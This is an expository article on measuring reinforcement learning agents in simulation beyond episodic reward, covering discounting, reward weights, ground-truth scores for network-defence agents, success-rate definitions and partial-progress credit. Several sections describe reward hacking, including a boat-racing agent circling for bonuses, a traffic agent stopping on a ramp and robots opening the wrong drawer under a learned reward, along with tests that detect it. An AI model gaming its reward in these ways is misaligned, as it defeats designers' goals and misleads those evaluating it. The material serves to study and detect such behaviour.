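# Measuring reinforcement learning agents in simulation when episodic reward is not enough

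## What episodic reward measures and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and driving systems, and they do much of the training and testing in simulators, where a crash does no damage. They usually judge a program by its episodic reward, the total reward it collects in a single run of the task. This number is easy to compute and often useful, but it leaves out much that matters in deciding whether a trained program is fit for its job.

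### The loop and its vocabulary

A simulator, or environment, keeps a state, which is everything it needs to compute what happens next, such as the position and speed of a robot and of the people around it. At each time step, the learning program receives an observation of some or all of that state and chooses an action. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a number, the reward. This repeats until the episode ends.

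A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. From here on, "agent" means a trained policy, and a rollout is one run of that policy from the start of an episode to its end. The return, which many papers call episodic reward, is the sum of the rewards in one rollout of $T$ steps:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Starting positions and simulated noise vary between rollouts, so evaluators run the policy many times and report the mean return as an estimate of the policy's expected return.

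The point where the sum of rewards stops affects which behaviour training favours. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open-source interface for simulators that separates two kinds of ending. An episode terminates when it reaches a state that ends it, such as a robot having fallen over, and is truncated when it reaches a time limit. In the paper's example of a car race, if crossing the line after the last lap terminates the episode, the best policy can cross it in a state that would lead to a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If a time limit truncates the race instead, training favours a car that could have kept going, even though this gives up some reward before the cutoff.

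Most training algorithms do not maximise the plain sum. They discount, which means that they multiply each later reward by another factor of $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1:

$$G_\gamma = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later is multiplied by about 0.37. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and favours reaching a reward sooner.

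Most results tables report returns without the discount. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that papers on Atari games report undiscounted totals although nearly all their agents learned from discounted ones, and asks researchers to state the discount factors for both training and evaluation. *Habitats* (2026) states that its policies train with a discount and that its evaluation adds up raw rewards for at most 100 steps in a card game and 1,000 in simulated physics tasks. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, defines a policy's performance as its expected discounted episodic return. Columns labeled "return" in two papers can therefore hold different quantities. Below, "return" means undiscounted return unless the text says otherwise.

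Dropping the discount makes the measure worse for some tasks. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues use a maze where the reward is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Without a discount, an agent that needs 1,000 steps to reach the exit scores the same as one that needs 100. They sensibly recommend keeping the discount in the measure when it is part of the task and leaving it out when it is only a device inside the learning algorithm.

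### Judging a policy or judging an algorithm

A training run begins from a random number, the seed, which determines much of what follows, including the network's initial weights and the random choices made during learning. Running the same algorithm with several seeds produces different policies, and sometimes the differences are large.

Evaluating a policy is a separate job from evaluating an algorithm. A company deciding which network to load onto its robots is evaluating one policy, so it freezes the network and runs many rollouts. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one is evaluating an algorithm and needs many training runs. Patterson and colleagues compare this to animal research, where researchers wouldn't describe a subspecies of rat after watching one rat in a maze. The textbook section *Evaluating RL Algorithms* recommends scoring an algorithm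 by its final policy if the agent can finish learning before deployment, or by the reward it collects while learning if it has to learn while deployed.

A large number of evaluation episodes can obscure how few training runs a result is based on. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), which tests learning methods on a simulated recommendation task, reports as its main result the mean return over the last 25 evaluations of each training run, with 100 episodes per evaluation and three seeds. Each method's mean therefore covers 7,500 episodes but only three training runs. The episodes give a much more precise estimate of how those three runs performed than of how a run with a fourth seed would perform.

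### Why return became the default

Training pushes a policy towards higher return, so return seems a natural measure of the policy, and every environment supplies the rewards needed to compute it. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) gave a large set of tasks a common interface, in which each step returns an observation, a reward, a flag for the end of the episode and some extra information. It defined final performance as the average reward per episode once learning is complete, and provided public scoreboards for the environments. An evaluation harness, the code that resets the simulator, runs the policy and computes the measures, could now score any agent on any task by adding up the rewards, without any task-specific code.

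Nothing else in the Gym interface is as portable across environments as reward. The flag that marks the end of an episode is not a substitute, because termination can mean success in one environment and failure in another. This is still true in Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Gym.

The argument that return is "what the agent optimises" holds only roughly, partly because of discounting. Castro notes that the standard Atari set-up also clips every reward to between −1 and 1, which lets one learning rate work across many games. The agent therefore gets the same training signal from a reward of 1 as from a reward of 1,000.

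### Four losses of information

In an invented example, the designer of a delivery robot gives it 10 points per parcel and deducts 1 point per collision. Agent A delivers one parcel without a collision, while Agent B delivers two parcels and has eight collisions.

| Agent | Parcels | Collisions | Return at 1 point per collision | Return at 2 points per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
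| B | 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Agent B scores higher under the original collision penalty, but A scores much higher when the penalty is 2 points per collision, even though the agents themselves are the same. The ranking flips at a penalty of 1.25, and the designer cannot tell from the agents' behaviour whether the penalty should be above or below that value.

Most rewards are a weighted sum of terms such as progress, energy use and collisions, with weights chosen by the designer. Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply every return by ten without changing how agents rank, so a return of 12 means little by itself. Changing one weight relative to the others can reverse the ranking. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also reverse it when episodes differ in length. For example, a bonus of 0.1 per step adds 10 points to a 100-step episode but only 5 to a 50-step episode.

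*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports how eight sets of authors designed their published reward functions for self-driving cars. All eight had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. That may be a workable way to get a car to drive in a simulator, but it gives no reason to treat the resulting trade-off between progress and collisions as a standard for comparing agents.

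Rewards can also offset penalties within an episode, which would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on the weights. The reward for B's second parcel offsets the penalty for its eight collisions. A return of 12 could also come from three parcels and eighteen collisions, or four parcels and twenty-eight collisions, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell these robots apart.

In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot that should pick up a moving treasure and then drive to a goal region. The reward subtracts the robot's distance from the goal at every step and adds 50 points for the treasure. After training with SAC, a standard algorithm, agents collected the treasure in 99.78% of episodes but reached the goal in only 11.04%, averaged over ten seeds. A simple hand-written steering rule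 always reached the goal but collected the treasure in only 17.30% of episodes. The return combines both parts of the task into one number. A robot that has the treasure can circle at a distance of 0.1 from the goal for 500 steps, half the maximum episode length, before the distance penalties cancel the 50 points. Bolychev and colleagues reported the two rates because the value of cumulative reward is "often difficult to interpret on its own".

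Averaging returns across episodes also lets good episodes offset bad ones. Suppose a delivery robot delivers two parcels without a collision in each of nine episodes, earning 20 points each time, and in the tenth delivers nothing and collides sixty times. Its mean return is 12, the same as B's. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), four training methods looked interchangeable when judged on means alone.

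Finally, the reward may not express the goal at all. The delivery robot's reward does not distinguish a scraped wall from an injured child, or measure whether the parcel arrived intact. An evaluator who stores every reward term for every rollout can later undo the weighting, the compensation and the averaging, but cannot use those terms to recover something the reward never measured.

Knox and colleagues used nine published reward functions for driving to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the functions gave the crash the higher return. The researchers then calculated the minimum number of kilometres per collision at which each function rates driving above staying parked. All nine minimums were below the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, though one function came from a racing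 game, where that standard is unfair. Even the strictest function would still rate a policy above staying parked if it crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

One argument for such lenient penalties is that a heavy collision penalty early in training may teach an agent that still drives badly to avoid the risk by not moving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Whichever approach is better for training, a penalty reduced to help a beginner learn is the wrong one for evaluating the trained agent.

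Of the 19 driving papers in their survey, 13 clearly included reward shaping, which means adding terms that reward a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight, rather than an outcome. The return then goes up when the agent follows the designer's advice, whether or not the advice was good. An agent can also learn to exploit gaps between the reward and the intended outcome, which researchers call reward hacking. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that mean episodic reward correlated poorly with a ground-truth score in its network-defence experiments.

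The reward hypothesis, a long-standing idea in the field, holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If so, a careful enough designer could always write a reward that expresses the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes what those conditions exclude, namely goals with outcomes that cannot be ranked against each other and goals with values that have no common measure. Someone who believes that no number of parcels makes up for an injured pedestrian has a goal of the second kind. In practice, evaluators face problems well before they reach these limits, since the driving rewards failed on a comparison that almost nobody would dispute.

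### Where return is enough

Return is still a good measure for some tasks. In chess, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the mean return is the win rate minus the loss rate, which covers most of what matters for a program built to win. Return also works well for an arcade game played for points. In both games, the reward is the goal, its scale comes from the rules rather than a designer's tuning, and a good game can make up for a bad one if the player cares about the average result.

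Return is also a reasonable measure when researchers compare algorithms on a fixed benchmark, because they want to know which method optimises a given signal better. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* reports mean episode length and reward per step alongside its returns, which takes little extra work and helps show whether a higher total comes from longer episodes or better steps. *Habitats* scores each policy under every reward function in its population, including those the policy did not train on, so a reader can see whether the policy does well only under its own reward.

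Most simulated tasks with a practical purpose are less like chess and more like the delivery robot. For those, an evaluator has more to find out than the return:

1. What would count as a good outcome if nobody had written a reward function, and can the harness compute it from the simulator's state?
2. How often does the agent succeed, how far do its failed rollouts get, and how direct is its path?
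3. Which reward terms produced the return?
4. How does the agent behave on the way, for instance how smoothly does it move?
5. How many safety violations does it commit, and do some of them fall in rollouts that count as successes?
6. How bad are the worst episodes, and how much do agents from different seeds differ?
7. If the decision needs a single score, how should the separate measures enter it?
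8. Could the test procedure or a flaw in the simulator have produced the result?
9. Does the ranking survive more seeds and other tasks?
10. How strong is the evidence that any of these measures changes which agent one should pick?

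## Scoring agents by a measure the training reward does not define

An evaluation can start from a description of a good outcome that doesn't mention reward. For the delivery robot, this might be the number of intact parcels at the right doors and the number of people hit on the way. The evaluator writes each quantity as a function of the simulator's state, adds it to the harness, and runs every candidate agent in the same environment, whatever reward it trained on. The resulting measure is reward-independent because changing the training reward may change the agent but not how the harness computes its score. Evaluators can therefore compare agents whose returns are in different units.

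### The network-defence study

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compares agents that defend computer networks by such a measure. Its simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, represents a network as connected machines, or nodes, which the researchers arranged in a line. An attacker enters at a fixed node and tries to take over as many nodes as it can. It attacks in 90% of time steps, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network, restore a node to a clean state or, in the main experiments, place a decoy.

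The researchers trained defenders on five reward functions, in networks of 2 to 50 nodes. The attacker moved first in each step in some experiments, the defender moved first in others, and the order was random in the rest. The researchers ran training 25 times for every combination, then tested each final policy in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

Their measure, the ground-truth score, is the number of nodes the attacker holds at a time step, taking the larger of two counts:

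$$\text{Score}(t) = \max(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}})$$

Here $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the count partway through the step, after one side has moved, and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the count at the end of it. If the attacker takes a third node and the defender then restores it, the score is 3, but the simulator computes the reward from the two nodes still compromised at the end. Lower scores are better.

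Agents trained on the same reward earned a higher return in the setting where the attacker held more of the network. When the attacker moves first, the best a defender can do is clean up after each attack. This gives an average score of 0.9 nodes, because an attack comes in 90% of steps, but the network is clean at the end of every step. Agents that earned 1 point per clean step collected the full 100 points per episode. When the defender moved first, agents trained on that reward held the attacker to 0.3 nodes on average but earned only 93.5 points.

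The table gives the average score for each reward across all network sizes and move orders. A sparse reward is zero in most situations, while a dense one responds to every change in the number of compromised nodes.

| Training reward | Reward at each step | Average nodes held by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if the attacker holds no nodes, −1 if it holds all | 2.00 |
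| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no nodes | 2.69 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per node held, plus penalties for the defender's actions | 6.21 |
| Dense negative | −1 per node held | 6.29 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds all nodes | 10.29 |

The largest networks dominate these averages. With 2 nodes, all five rewards scored between 0.60 and 1.19, and the complex dense reward slightly beat the sparse positive-negative one. With 50 nodes, the two best rewards scored 6.58 and 9.75, while the dense ones scored 16.06 and 17.78.

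Returns alone would have been misleading about the sparse negative reward, because a defender can earn a perfect return under it by keeping a single node clean. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward had a mean return of 0.0, the best possible value, while the attacker held a mean of 9.3 nodes. Both means are taken over training runs and network sizes.

The failure of the dense negative reward is more surprising, because this reward is almost the ground-truth score with a minus sign, except that it counts nodes at the end of the step. Agents trained on it still let the attacker hold more than twice as many nodes as agents trained on the sparse positive reward did. Because a reward can closely match the evaluator's measure and still be hard to learn from, it is better to score the trained agent than to inspect the reward function. Bates and colleagues note that sparse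 rewards work well here partly because each episode starts with a clean network, so the agent receives the reward straight away, but they do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

### One measure, several winners

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is closer to a company network. It has 13 machines in three subnets, and the attacker must move from user machines through enterprise machines to an operational server. The default reward deducts 0.1 per step for a compromised user machine, 1 for a compromised enterprise machine, 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 each time the defender restores a machine. The sparse positive reward is +1 when no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. The sparse positive-negative version also deducts 1 when the attacker disrupts the server.

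| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth score, average | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Ground-truth score, worst 5% of rollouts | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to enterprise machines per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Default reward per step, mean | −1.37 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
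| Default reward per step, median | −0.97 | −0.96 | −1.09 |

The sparse positive agents have a slightly better average ground-truth score, but the default agents do much better in the worst 5% of rollouts (a form of CVaR), and their operational server has about a ninth as many disruptions. When Bates and colleagues repeated the experiment with DQN, another training algorithm, the sparse positive agents again had a better average score (1.48 against 1.57, where lower is better) but a worse tail score (2.97 against 2.32).

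They also put all the agents on a common scale by scoring them on the default reward. On that scale, the default agents have the highest mean and the sparse positive-negative agents have the highest median. The best agents are therefore different under each of three reasonable summaries.

Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse positive agents because those agents mostly confine the attacker to user machines, where it can do the least damage. They consider sacrificing enterprise machines to protect the server untenable in a real network. That is reasonable for an office network, but an operator whose server controls a power station would probably choose the default agents. The ground-truth score counts every machine equally, so it cannot show which agents suit a particular network.

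A reward's stated aim is also a poor guide to how often agents disrupt the server. Agents trained with a deduction for disruptions caused about nine times as many as agents trained on the sparse positive reward alone. A fourth group, whose reward penalised only disruptions, caused the most, at 4.93 per episode. As those agents improve, they incur the penalty less often and have less to learn from.

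### Reward hacking and the test for it

An independent measure can also expose reward hacking, where an agent exploits a gap between its reward and the intended outcome. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent could earn more reward by circling and hitting the same green blocks repeatedly, because each hit earned a bonus (DeepMind, 2020). According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players. A harness that also logged finishing times would have exposed the problem.

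Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$. A proxy reward and the true reward are a hackable pair if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

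Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone, worth 1 point to the owner, than for cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

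Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable under this definition only if the two rank all policies identically or one is constant. Almost every reward in practical use is therefore hackable in principle. An evaluator can find out whether a particular agent has hacked its reward.

Evaluators can test for reward hacking by computing the training return and an independent measure on the same rollouts at several points during training. If the return rises while the independent measure falls, the agent is hacking its reward. Both measures often rise together at first, so an early check alone can miss a later collapse in the independent one.

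Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, applied this test systematically. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulators of road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, and scored the trained agents with a separate "true" reward representing the designer's goal. As they gave the agents larger networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four of those cases.

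In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the reward used average speed as a stand-in for short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never finished its trip.

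Checking beforehand that a proxy correlates with the goal is not enough. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 rollouts and found hacking even where it was strongly positive. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made this observation the basis of a definition. They start from a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking has occurred if an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

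$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The correlation breaks down because training takes the agent to states that the base policy rarely reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so their driving contains almost no evidence about what average speed indicates when someone does. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds in three of the simulators.

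| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

This version of the test suits an evaluator who receives a finished agent without its training history, because it requires only the agent, a baseline and a harness that runs both. It also distinguishes agents that hack the reward from those that are merely mediocre. However, the result depends on the baseline, and almost any agent will pass if the baseline is bad enough.

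Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, built on this framework to work out how bad the true reward could be when nobody can observe it. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and that their correlation there is $r$. If the agent's average proxy reward is $P$, its improvement in true reward over the base policy is at least

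$$rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ grows as the agent's mix of states and actions departs from that of the base policy. A high proxy reward therefore guarantees less the further the agent has strayed, and the bound does not apply at all if the agent reaches situations that the base policy never visits. Someone also has to supply a value for $r$, which is hard to know without the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained agents to do well in the worst case and report better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which keeps the agent close to the base policy. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the worst case is what their agents trained on, though they also report higher average rewards over a wide range of correlations.

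### When success and hacking rise together

The standard test can miss hacking if success rate is the only independent measure. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CRITICHACK* with learned visual rewards, which are neural networks that score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. One such network, Robometer, takes eight frames from a rollout and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded.

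The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet in simulation. The harness labelled each rollout using the drawer positions, which Robometer never receives. A rollout succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. After training on Robometer's score, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9, averaged over five training runs. In a control experiment, training the same initial policy on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. An evaluator who tracked only the Robometer agents' return and success rate would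 have seen both improve and missed the rise in wrong-object failures.

Robometer also looked accurate by the usual check. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, this dropped to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures involved little progress on any drawer and were easy to score low.

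A short calculation explains why training amplified the mistake. Suppose that training maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from the initial policy $\pi_0$. In the best solution, the probability of a rollout $\tau$ is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong and training changes the policy only slightly, a type of outcome becomes more common if and only if its average reward is above the average over all rollouts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all rollouts. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both became more common, and low-scoring failures became less common, even though Robometer did not score the wrong drawer above the right one.

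This gives evaluators a check to run before any training:

1. Run the initial policy in the simulator and label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
3. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they could replace.

The check needed between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby. The check flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes, and training on Robometer raised the share of wrong-object stacks in that arrangement from 20% to 69%. Training eliminated wrong-object stacks in the other two.

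The problem also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

Stronger optimisation can turn this into hacking that the standard test does detect. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the robot's network. One run raised the Robometer score from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 rollouts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

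Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each rollout, they returned the objects not named in the instruction to their starting positions in the simulator, rendered the frames again and scored them with Robometer. Training on this score raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's record.

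A harness therefore needs to count specific failures as well as successes, and someone has to think of those failures first. Even the definition of a wrong-object failure was incomplete, because it excluded rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers. Luo and colleagues separately counted every rollout in which the robot opened the upper drawer, and that share rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer, compared with 5.0 with the control.

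*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known shortcuts into an environment so that code can reliably detect whether an agent uses them. The experiments involved language models playing text games, but a robot simulator could contain planted shortcuts too. These shortcuts would show whether an agent tends to exploit a flaw it finds, but not whether it has found one that nobody planted.

### The independent measure is also a proxy

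One objection to this approach is that the independent measure is itself only a stand-in for what the designer cares about. In the insulin simulator, for example, Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the true goal and the patient's health risk as the flawed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same task with health as the true goal and a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Both choices are defensible, and an agent that passes one test could fail the other.

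The objection is correct, but it is mostly an argument for using several measures. An agent that exploits a gap in its reward may by chance look good on one independent measure, but it is less likely to look good on four that record different things. In MiniCAGE, reporting server disruptions next to the average score reveals a trade-off that neither number shows alone.

It also matters that the agent has not been trained on the measure. Reward hacking happens because training searches for whatever raises the reward, including flaws in the reward itself. A measure with similar flaws can still be informative if the agent has not been trained to exploit them. In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large learned reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not report an agent trained on the large model because they found that enough optimisation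 could hack it too, but it was still good enough to expose the smaller model's failure.

If a measure is clearly better than the current reward, training on it is often the right decision. In the traffic simulator, agents trained on the true reward did far better than agents trained on average speed. Once a measure is used for training, it is no longer independent of the reward, and the evaluator has to hold back another one.

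Selecting agents by a score has a similar but weaker effect. Someone who saves 200 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best ground-truth score has searched for flaws in that score, even though no training algorithm used it. Luo and colleagues avoided this in the drawer experiments by deciding in advance to evaluate the policy from the last of 40 training rounds.

Measures that depend on the simulator's internal state are also unavailable outside the simulator. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the defender of a real network can't see which machines an attacker controls, and they present their score as a tool for training and evaluation only. For a physical robot, Luo and colleagues suggest that a person label outcomes from video, which is practical for the few hundred rollouts of an evaluation but not for the thousands in a training run.

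## Success rates, partial progress and path efficiency

The most common reward-independent measure is the success rate, the fraction of rollouts that meet a stated condition. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, defines a success condition for each task because reward values do not directly indicate how successful a policy is. Readers can understand a success rate without knowing the reward function. However, defining the condition involves several choices, so two research groups can report different measures under the same name.

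### Writing the success condition

A typical condition compares a distance with a threshold. Let $d_t$ be the distance between an object and its goal at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the distance below which the object counts as being at the goal. The margin $m_t = \varepsilon - d_t$ is then positive whenever the object is close enough. Evaluators commonly use one of three rules for a rollout of $T$ steps:

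- Success at any moment: $\max_t m_t > 0$.
- Success at the end: $m_T > 0$.
- Sustained success: $m_t > 0$ for $k$ steps in a row.

A rollout that meets either of the last two rules also meets the first, so counting success at any moment never gives a lower rate than the other two.

Meta-World counts an episode as a success if the agent meets the task's success condition at any step. The Farama Foundation's testing guide, *Evaluation*, gives an agent one episode of up to 500 steps for each of 50 goal positions per task. Its sample code stops the episode as soon as the condition holds, so an agent that would have knocked the object away a moment later still succeeds. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) keeps this rule for comparability and notes that it is less restrictive than requiring success at the end. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder,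 Weng and colleagues, 2026) also counts momentary successes when testing robots trained on rewards from a video model.

*Video2STL* (2026) reports both numbers for agents trained with three kinds of reward on four tasks in the robot simulator ManiSkill3.

| Training reward | Success at any moment | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Specification generated from video (Video2STL) | 85.8% | 67.0% |
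| ManiSkill's own reward | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Reward written by a language model (Text2Reward) | 65.0% | 42.3% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the rates are 19 to 23 points lower at the end. The gap also depends on the task. Agents trained with Video2STL scored 95% and 93% at pushing a cube to a target, but 91% and 75% at placing a sphere, probably because a sphere is more likely to roll away.

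Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, tested how long successes last. They took 47 successful rollouts of a task in which an agent puts two mugs on two plates, and let the agent continue for one more second. The success condition held for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one of the others, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it 26.5 mm. Some of the remaining 30 may have been brief wobbles, which checking again a few seconds later would reveal.

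Navigation researchers deal with momentary success by making the agent signal that it has finished. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends giving the agent a "DONE" action and judging its position when it uses that action, so an agent that passes the goal but doesn't use the action there fails. Many papers also report the oracle success rate, which counts a rollout as a success if the agent was near the goal at any step. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) points out that a large gap between the two rates indicates that the agent has trouble learning when to stop.

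The meaning of "near" also needs care. Anderson and colleagues recommend measuring the shortest path the agent could walk, because a robot on the wrong side of a wall may be half a metre from its goal in a straight line and 20 metres away on foot. For the task of finding an object such as a chair, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, propose four requirements:

1. The agent issues a stop action.
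2. It stands somewhere that a robot of its size can stand.
3. It is within about 1 metre of the object's surface.
4. At least one pixel of the object is in its camera view.

They also describe a looser version of the last requirement, in which the agent only has to be able to see the object by turning its camera. Papers on "finding a chair" can therefore differ in whether the robot has to be looking at the chair.

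A success threshold can also make agents look more different than they are. The two-mug task requires the centre of each mug to be within 30 mm of the centre of its plate. The agent VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 rollouts, while another agent, π0.5, succeeded in 45 of 50. π0.5 missed the threshold by less than 4 mm in all five failures, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit inspected these and found both mugs resting on their plates each time.

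That inspection was useful, but relabelling only the lower-scoring agent's failures would bias a comparison. It is safer to store the margin of every rollout, fix the main threshold in advance, and recompute both agents' success rates over a range of thresholds. If moving the threshold by a few millimetres changes the ranking, the evaluator should treat the ranking as weak evidence of which agent is better.

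### Time limits and repeated attempts

A long time limit lets a clumsy agent keep trying. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, describes an agent that put a spoon in a bowl in 80% of simulated rollouts. In the report's example, the robot needed ten tries to pick up the spoon, and it retried in a similar way in nearly every episode. A much shorter limit would probably have turned many of these successes into failures.

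Some evaluators set a number of attempts as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds on 40% of single attempts would succeed in 92% of episodes with five attempts. In practice they rarely are, because a failed attempt can make the task harder. When the X2Real agent misplaced a pair of glasses in simulation, the glasses' legs could fold, leaving the agent in a situation it could not handle. Its success rate on that task was 0% despite repeated tries.

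*FAR* (2026), a method for recovering from failed attempts, allows up to five attempts per episode in its main simulated tests. Its second set of experiments, on improving the policy, allows five attempts on three tasks and three attempts on three other tasks, so success rates from the two groups are not directly comparable.

The number of attempts allowed can change which agent looks best. *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a robot policy on a physical sorting task, using the same 20 starting arrangements for each. The version trained only on 35 human demonstrations succeeded in 70% of trials, both on the first attempt and within three attempts. The version also trained on simulated data succeeded in 65% on the first attempt and 85% within three. The first-attempt results differ by one trial (14 against 13), which is very weak evidence that the demonstrations-only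 version is better on first attempts. Success within three attempts matters more in a warehouse where a second grasp takes a few seconds, while first-attempt success matters more in a laboratory where the robot handles glass tubes.

### Credit for partial progress

An agent that completes 90% of a task every time has the same success rate as one that never moves, namely 0%. Partial-progress scores distinguish them by giving credit for stages. In X2Real, each task is a set of stages with a record of which must come before which. To put a medicine bottle away, for example, the robot has to open a drawer, pick up the bottle, place it inside and close the drawer. The simulator checks a stage only once the stages it depends on are complete, and a completed stage stays complete for the rest of the rollout. The designers divide ten points among the stages of each task:

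$$Q = \sum_v w_v d_v, \qquad \sum_v w_v = 10$$

Here $w_v$ is the number of points for stage $v$, and $d_v$ is 1 if the agent completed it and 0 otherwise. If the four stages in the drawer task were worth 2, 2, 4 and 2 points, an agent that put the bottle inside but left the drawer open would score 8.

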